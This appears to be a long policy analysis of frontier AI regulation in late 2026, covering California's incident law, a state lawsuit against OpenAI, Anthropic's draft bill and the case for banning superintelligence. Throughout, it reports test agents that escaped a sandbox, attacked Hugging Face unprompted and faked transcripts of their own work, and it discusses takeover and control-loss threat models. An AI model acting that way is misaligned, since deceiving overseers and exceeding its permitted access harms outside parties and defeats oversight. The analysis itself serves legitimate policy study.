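SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force in the United States in July. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require serious harm to have happened already. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused none of these harms.

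The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of the July agents faked the transcripts of their own work, which seems to fit. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but that exception probably would not apply because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking. However, the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks a developer can't judge that with confidence. A company that preferred not to report could defend that choice fairly easily.

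SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it is not publicly known whether the leading prototype passed that threshold. If it did and the deception qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 5 August at the latest. OpenAI had already said publicly that it was responsible by then, so the law would have added little to what the public knew, though it would matter more with a company that wanted to stay silent.

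New York's 72-hour limit would have moved that deadline up to 24 July if the RAISE Act had been in force. But the limit applies only to incidents that qualify, and New York's final text largely follows California's definition. Illinois's audits might have helped earlier, because an auditor who examined the test environment could have found the weakness before the agents did. An annual audit could easily have missed it, though, because developers set up new tests far more often than once a year. The White House accord, which includes internal controls and audits aimed at this kind of failure, did not exist yet.

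Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a better definition. The Institute's main proposal is to base reporting on events that anyone can recognise instead of on judgments about risk. A developer would have to report whenever a model circumvents its controls or carries out a cyberattack without being instructed to, whether or not anyone is hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, because better methods may soon produce very dangerous models with less computation. To follow up on reports, the state would also be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved.

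These changes would produce many more reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if every frontier laboratory reported a similar number each year, an emergency office with a few technical staff could read them all. Deciding which incidents were early signs of something worse would be harder, and would require people who understand the experiments. Other governments are no better prepared. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

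### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two general laws that long predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law allows the state to stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by the community, and officials have traditionally used it against problems such as polluted water and blocked roads.

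The complaint attributes the break-in to ordinary carelessness rather than "rogue" machines. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such experiments under strict control. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

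OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting misaligned agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, but a better argument for a rule that applies to all of them. A suit against one company can't create such a rule directly.

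The deception claim mainly concerns the public and OpenAI's own customers, while the nuisance claim concerns the danger to outsiders such as Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company does not injure the whole community. The complaint already addresses this objection by describing other attacks, including on databases of widely used code and on a foreign government's health records, and by arguing that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next.

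Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safety practices and counted each person as a violation by both, the total would be $5 billion. The court has wide discretion over how to count, so the penalty is hard to predict. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. The order on testing could have the most lasting effect, because a judge could supervise the laboratory's experiments for years.

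General law can therefore apply to a frontier event without a compute threshold or a definition of superintelligence. The Florida Attorney General is using the same two kinds of law against ChatGPT's effects on its users. But California sued four months after the attack and had OpenAI's public admission to build on. California alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even a state with subpoena power may struggle to get evidence.

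Criminal liability is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI sees an arguable case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being told to by anyone at the company. The Institute wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

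### Federal override and Anthropic's draft bill

All of these state actions depend on Congress leaving states free to act, because a federal statute can override state law (known as preemption). In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. The California Attorney General and other state officials opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it that July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the dispute returned to Congress in 2026.

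Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable case on frontier AI. A model is the same in New York as in California, and filing three incident reports on three deadlines may distract a laboratory's staff from containing an attack. California's SB 53 already offers a partial solution. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that a developer can satisfy the state's reporting duty by following a federal standard that California has accepted as at least as strict. This removes duplicate paperwork and still lets the state act when the federal standard is too weak.

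Anthropic's draft bill would go further. Anthropic showed the confidential text to congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine laboratories and their frontier models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

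The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July prototype did two of these three things, but the known damage was far below both thresholds. Officials could not have stopped its use unless they could show that far greater harm was imminent.

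The bill would also override some state laws, which could remove protections against harm from deployed AI. Suppose Congress barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" the safety of frontier models. California's companion chatbot law requires a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a companion runs on a frontier model, its maker could argue that the requirement relates to the model's safety and is therefore void. The federal statute would not replace that requirement, because one teenager's death is far below a threshold of 50. Courts have sometimes read such phrases very broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a law deregulating airlines had overridden state rules "relating to" fares, so states could not apply their rules on deceptive advertising to air fares.

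A broad override could also weaken control of frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. California's suit suggests one way this might happen. Today a state can ask a judge to restrain a laboratory as a public nuisance without proving that 50 deaths are imminent. The state would lose that option if the federal test became the only one.

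Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but thought Anthropic was offering to fix details of a bill that was fundamentally wrong.

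Anthropic admitted that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A more precise clause could name the state duties it replaces, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting frontier incidents, and expressly preserve state laws on consumer protection, children, discrimination and professional licensing. Congress would still have to decide whether states keep the power to seek a court order against a dangerous laboratory, since public nuisance law can address the risks of both deployed and frontier AI.

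## The argument for hard legal limits on frontier AI

No European or American law on frontier AI forbids a company from building a model because of what the model could do. In October 2025, more than 800 public figures signed a statement calling for a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) names Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the statement's supporters.

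The argument for such a law has five premises, though its supporters rarely set them all out in one place:

1. Some AI systems that companies may build could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nobody can yet show in advance that such a system would stay under control.
3. The harm can come before the system's release.
4. Penalties after the event would neither deter the harm nor repair it.
5. Governments can enforce a limit, across borders too, at an acceptable cost in lost benefits.

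Each premise rules out a milder remedy. If harm came only after release, for example, a check before release would be enough. The argument applies only to systems capable of irreversible harm, so someone could accept all of it and still leave AI tools that screen job applicants or read X-rays to existing channels.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Miotti, who founded the non-profit ControlAI, argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares such systems with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He writes that a bomb is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

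Some AI researchers expect the danger soon. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, warned that AI systems could take over from people. His worry is that ordinary training may teach models to deceive whoever is grading them, because developers reward high scores and a model that fools the scorer earns the same reward as one that does the work. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this account well, because the agents attacked mainly to learn how their scorer worked. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover, since the agents were trying to pass and showed no sign of seeking power.

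According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Such forecasts are judgements. People who work with unreleased models know things that outsiders don't, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to check their forecasts against.

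Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, rejects the premise in his reply to Miotti, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. His first reason is that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so it makes no sense to speak of machines exceeding ours. He may be right, but the premise doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. A system could do irreversible harm by being very good at a few things, such as breaking into computers or designing viruses, and testers can measure those abilities separately.

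Kaplan also argues that self-improvement always levels off. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the browser will never deliver the page before the user asks for it. AI research presumably has a limit too, but the browser example doesn't show where it lies, and it could be far above human ability. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes models cannot yet build their successors without people but could do so "in the near future".

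Kaplan's last reason is that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He wrote the day after news of the July break-in spread, and he took the incident as confirmation. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and asked for aggressive hacking, and according to Kaplan, the program finished its task and "dutifully reported its results". METR's investigation, published in August, does not support that description of the program's behavior. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them faked the transcripts of their own work. Kaplan is right that the agents showed no wish for freedom, but a system that will do almost anything for a good score can cause a lot of damage without wanting freedom.

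The most specific near-term warning falls short of this premise. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could rebuild the machines. They could not recover in the same way from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, but so far researchers infer both possibilities from trends.

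Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to hurt and oppress one another. His concern is a reason to worry about different systems, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a small group with an obedient model might also start a pandemic. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a 2025 article from the Washington think tank Brookings, took a middle position. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks "for the time being", while making sure they understood the existential one. That was reasonable advice for 2025, but the July break-in and the faster pace of AI research since then make it harder to postpone dealing with the existential risk.

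The premise is only that irreversible harm is possible, and none of the objections rules that out. The likelihood of such harm is still disputed, and it affects how much a government should be willing to give up to prevent it.

### Whether anyone can show control in advance

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and that leading researchers say no method of controlling it is in sight. Miotti says this is because engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a language model comes out of a training process whose results even its developers can't fully read. Miotti quotes Amodei as saying that we understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside these models.

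OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further, warning in a memo that even if a system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If they are right, this premise could hold even if alignment were solved.

Kaplan thinks AI has become easier to inspect, since anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" label and read how it is interpreting a request. Written reasoning is useful for reconstructing a failure, and the July investigators relied on it to work out what the agents were after. But it is not enough to rule a failure out. The investigators read it weeks after the attack, with AI tools they considered unreliable, and agents can make the record misleading by faking transcripts.

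The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They regard AI as a tool that we can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

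On this view, the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 look like ordinary engineering failures. OpenAI's July test combined some impossible tasks, a leaky sandbox and a late alarm, and each fault has a familiar fix. Most of this account is sound.

But OpenAI also believed its sandbox was sealed. Better engineering would probably have kept the agents in, but the premise is only that nobody had shown beforehand that they would stay in.

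Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it. Someone could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still want protection in case it isn't, much as homeowners who don't expect a fire still buy insurance.

A critic might also ask what "show" means, because engineers cannot prove that an aircraft will never crash. They test it, fly it and learn from accidents. That method depends on surviving the accidents. For a system capable of irreversible harm, developers would have to rely on tests of weaker models or on contained tests, and a more capable system might behave differently from the weaker models or escape containment. But a very high standard of proof would make a temporary limit permanent.

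The word "yet" in the premise allows for optimism about future research. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating, whereas today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His optimism is about what research could achieve, so it is compatible with the premise as it stands in December 2026.

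### Whether the harm can come before release

The July break-in only partly settles this question. The leading model in the attack was a prototype with no customers, but the known damage was small and mostly repairable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, not development. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and the slow process of people changing their habits to use them. They looked at about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as tools that score the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. Caution explains much of the delay in adopting newer methods. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of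 its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

This is good evidence about deployed AI, and it supports leaving hospital software to regulators who have time to examine it, but it is less reassuring about frontier laboratories. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's prototype or changed its habits to accommodate it. Slow adoption gave the company no protection because the agents reached it through computers already connected to the internet.

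AI laboratories have also been quick to adopt the technology themselves. OpenAI, for example, uses agents heavily in its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits the speed of discovery, because drug trials and social experiments take time and carry risks for the people in them. That limit still holds for medicine, but it hardly applies to mathematics, programming or hacking, where a model can try an idea and check the result on a computer. Unreleased models have made some of their most striking advances in these fields.

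On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A practical attack would have been dangerous even before the models were released, because a thief would have needed to steal only the method. VandeHei and Allen also report that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think it would no longer be safe to release the companies' strongest internal models. Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from theft or an accident during a test.

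Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a network connection is a kind of deployment. That reply would preserve their general claim, but a rule on deployment would then have to apply inside the laboratory, which is what supporters of the premise want.

### Whether penalties after the event are enough

The hypothetical calculation in the discussion of liability showed how little a company has to lose from a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth, and no court can remedy human extinction. But a company can pay for smaller failures, and the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity may make it more careful.

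Since July, Anthropic has taken safety steps that cost it money and that no court ordered, which is some evidence that companies do respond without a legal limit. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic has also searched its own systems for security problems and repaired over 18,000 of them.

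A company's voluntary precautions can be weaker than those its own leader wants required by law. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that the law require 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competitive pressure and investors' expectations of new models. A company that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but no such agreement followed.

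A prohibition would need penalties too, but a government could fine a company for starting a forbidden training run, while the company still exists to pay and before anyone has been hurt. If the government waits for the catastrophe, it may find no one able to pay. The premise is therefore sound for irreversible harm but mostly false for incidents like the one in July, which liability can handle if the victim can find out who was responsible.

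### Whether governments can enforce a limit

Miotti argues that enforcement is feasible because few companies can make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres that use these chips draw as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. Under the treaty Miotti proposes, each member would prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and members would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it elsewhere.

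Governments can stop a model within their own borders. Miotti recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. The stop did not last, since a newer version of Fable was on public sale by November, but it took effect without a new statute.

Kaplan objects that satellite images don't show what a data centre is for. The same building could process Amazon orders, stream films or mine bitcoin, and treating every large one as a superintelligence project would be "like assuming that all speedboats off the coast of South America are running drugs". This is a sound objection to relying on satellites alone. Similarly, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors go inside. An AI treaty would also need inspectors, or records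 from the chips themselves, and states would have to admit those inspectors to some of their most valuable commercial sites.

Legislatures have banned things that didn't yet exist, though Kaplan also says this can't be done. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person, and in 1995 governments agreed a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Those laws worked because officials could recognise a cloned embryo or a laser built to blind. Kaplan's better point is that no agreed test separates a superintelligent system from its predecessors, and a usable law would have to supply one.

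Hunt and Miotti are both encouraged by arms control. Hunt cites the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified. Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and four of them acquired theirs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has lived with this because a government that owns a bomb can decide not to use it. An AI treaty that failed four times would be of little use if a single uncontrollable system could be fatal.

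Enforcement may also get harder. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed for superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible. Miotti treats this as a reason to act quickly, but it also means a ban that works at first could fail later. A treaty would at best delay superintelligence, and its value would depend on what researchers did in the meantime.

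The most common objection to any limit is that China would keep developing AI and win. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

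Miotti and Browne reply that no state has an interest in anyone building a system that nobody can control. If they are right about control, a country would gain nothing by winning the race, because it could not control what it had built. The China objection is therefore strongest if control is possible but difficult, which would give the first country to achieve it a great advantage. The objection also still applies if control is impossible but one government wrongly believes otherwise. Shared danger does not by itself produce trust, so each side would want to verify what the other was doing.

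There are some signs of cooperation. Amodei welcomes an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, and Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Neither is close to an inspection regime. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), by Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, sensibly discusses runaway AI and the rivalry together, because a limit that one side ignores could leave the danger in place and change only who owns the AI.

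One objection to hard limits is that they would sacrifice AI's benefits. Kaplan points out that road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide and believes self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90 percent. But a limit on superintelligence would not ban driving software, so this example conflates deployed and frontier AI. Kaplan's example of a universal vaccine supports the objection better, because that research may well depend on the most capable models. Delay also harms people. Amodei mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

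A limit is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the cost of the disaster, exceeds the benefits lost. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay costs the world $2 trillion. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay must lower its probability by 20 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, 0.2 points is enough, which is a fiftieth of the 10% risk that Hubinger considers a minimum. This is why people who believe in irreversible harm accept delays that look absurd to others. A proper estimate would also count the pandemics or famines that better AI might have prevented.

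Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence will make matters much worse. For example, a limit that left a few licensed companies in control of the best models could add to the inequality that the two expect from AI anyway.

This is the least secure of the five premises. Enforcement looks feasible within one country and may be feasible between the main chip-making democracies, but there is no working example yet of enforcement that includes China. The acceptable cost also depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

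### Three remedies compared

Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish which law to adopt. The table compares three remedies by the assumptions each depends on.

| Premise | Permanent ban | Prohibition until safety is shown and the public agrees | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm could be irreversible | Needed | Needed | Not strictly needed, since severe but repairable harm could justify it |
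| Nobody can show control in advance | Needed in a stronger form, that nobody ever will | Needed as it stands | Needed in a weaker form, that companies cannot be trusted to judge it alone |
| Harm can come before release | Needed | Needed | Needed for its rules on training and internal use |
| Penalties come too late | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A limit is enforceable at acceptable cost | Worldwide and indefinitely | Worldwide, until both conditions are met | In the United States first, with coordination abroad later |

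A permanent ban is the hardest limit to justify because it assumes that no future research could make superintelligence safe. That is much harder to defend than the claim that nobody can do so today. Few people explicitly call for a permanent ban. Miotti comes closest, by setting no condition for lifting the prohibition, but the objection that no technical solution is "in sight" would no longer apply if one appeared.

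The 2025 statement avoids that difficulty by making the prohibition conditional, but it leaves open who would decide that the conditions had been met. Scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, so requiring consensus could give a determined minority a veto. The requirement of public support rests on a democratic argument that is outside the five premises and that evidence about safety cannot settle. A perfectly safe system could still put most people out of work or concentrate power in one company, and the signatories evidently think the public should have a say in that.

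Altman and Brockman's memo describes a staged version. Companies would share limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and a laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Researchers would have evidence from each stage before the next began, but someone would still have to measure the thresholds.

Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies would have to wait between producing a much stronger model and building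 its successor. Finally, capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up. The plan is a hard limit in that it could block training as well as set conditions on use, although Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster and faster. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a third, to four months, then 2.7, and so on. Ten generations would take just under 18 months. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the nine waits would bring the total to about 44 months, and there could never be more than about four generations a year. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the total would be only about 22 months. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that research stops during the wait, when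 in practice people and older models would keep working.

With two model generations a year, a 90-day wait for each would add up to about six months annually. That would use up a six-month lead over China within a year if China did not wait and no other research continued. The real loss would be smaller, but the China objection still applies to Amodei's plan even though it avoids the word "pause".

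The wait would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test rather than while a model was building its successor. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the leaking sandbox or the message board. More testing also creates more chances for something to escape, so a law that required tests would have to require secure places to run them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

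David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell one family of models, and that such rules cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

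One reply is that Amodei's rules cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would not apply to those models. A firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. These replies conflict, because exempting small models avoids the costs that Sacks complains about but leaves that danger unaddressed.

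Sacks's charge is more convincing for companies just below the frontier. A challenger about to catch up with Anthropic would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. Public funding for the evaluators would reduce that cost and make the evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine.

Other critics object more to the plan's source than to its contents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated these rules. The suspicion is reasonable, given that Anthropic's draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws. But Amodei has since said that a federal law should be mainly "a floor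 rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Leaving oversight to the companies does not protect against their influence. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler of Brookings (2026) argues that the voluntary White House accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A law at least allows legislators to choose the evaluators, set the thresholds and decide who pays.

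The charge that AI regulation favors large companies applies less well to an outright prohibition on superintelligence. Such a law would bind the richest laboratories first, since they are the ones trying to build it, and would give smaller rivals time to catch up. It would place no burden on a small company until that company also tried to build a prohibited system.

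## How a legal limit could tell banned systems from permitted tools

A ban on superintelligence can avoid restricting hospital software and small companies only if engineers, inspectors and judges can tell which systems it covers. Lawmakers could define the limit by comparing AI with human ability, naming dangerous capabilities, describing the outcome they fear, measuring the computation used in training, or requiring a combination of traits.

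Three systems make good tests of any definition. The first is an image reader that only marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The second is a public model, a leading product of late 2026 such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The third is a hypothetical, unreleased research model that can do AI research unaided, from choosing a question to training a better model. A legislator who accepts the case for hard limits on frontier AI would want to permit the image reader and stop the research model. The public model is the contested case, because vast numbers of people rely on such models and OpenAI rated a slightly older one "Critical" for cybersecurity.

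The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on other advanced models until a new federal department has staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell them (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it is still worth studying closely because its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks.

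### Comparison with human ability

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than the usual definition, which requires AI to surpass the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Under the summary's wording, AI only has to match humans, who need not be experts, and a "broad range" of tasks could be far less than nearly all of them.

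Public models probably meet that definition already. A leading model can write a working program, format a legal contract and translate a letter into Korean, while an average adult cannot do all three. GPT-6 Astra's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that models meet the definition. A developer could reply that Astra did much worse on tests of professional work, but the definition requires only a broad range of tasks, so failing some of them is a weak defense. A better argument is that "human performance" means the performance of someone trained for the task, so a model's contracts would have to be about as good as a lawyer's.

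The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. The same Astra model did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own tools than with the standard set. If adding tools counts as an easy modification, a legal model could become illegal because someone else wrote better software to run it.

A press release from the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, set a different standard. It described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out a system that only equals it. The bill the two lawmakers introduced later that month is closer to the press release. According to Stan, it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

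"Most" is better than "a broad range" because it suggests a count, but it still doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a public model does better than an average adult on 85, better than a typical professional on 55, and better than the best specialist on 15.

| Wording | Compared with an average adult (85 tasks) | Compared with a typical professional (55 tasks) | Compared with the best specialist (15 tasks) |
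|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Exceeds humans in most | Banned | Banned by a small margin | Permitted |

The choice of comparison matters more here than the change in wording. The choice of tasks also matters. If the regulator replaced ten of the programming tasks with ten that involve calming an angry customer or managing a team, the result of the comparison with professionals could reverse.

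The image reader would be permitted under either wording, because reading mammograms is one task in one domain, however well the software does it. A company that sells software for detecting 200 conditions might worry that 200 diagnoses could look like a broad range of tasks under the phrase "domains or tasks", but deleting "or tasks" would remove that worry.

The research model could fall outside the limit. It might be brilliant at programming, mathematics and machine learning but poor at law, history and dealing with people, and so beat humans in fewer than half of the listed domains. It could still train a successor that beats humans in every domain on the list.

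### Named dangerous capabilities

The introduced bill, S. 5493, has a second prohibition that would cover the research model. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Schlangen, 2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them, and a company's internal use counts as deployment.

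The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call mentions three others: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The list also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

This approach has an advantage over comparing models with humans. A tester can give a model a research problem, a budget of computing power and no help, and see whether it produces a better model. The research model would fall under the ban on this test, even if it were bad at ordinary tasks such as writing letters.

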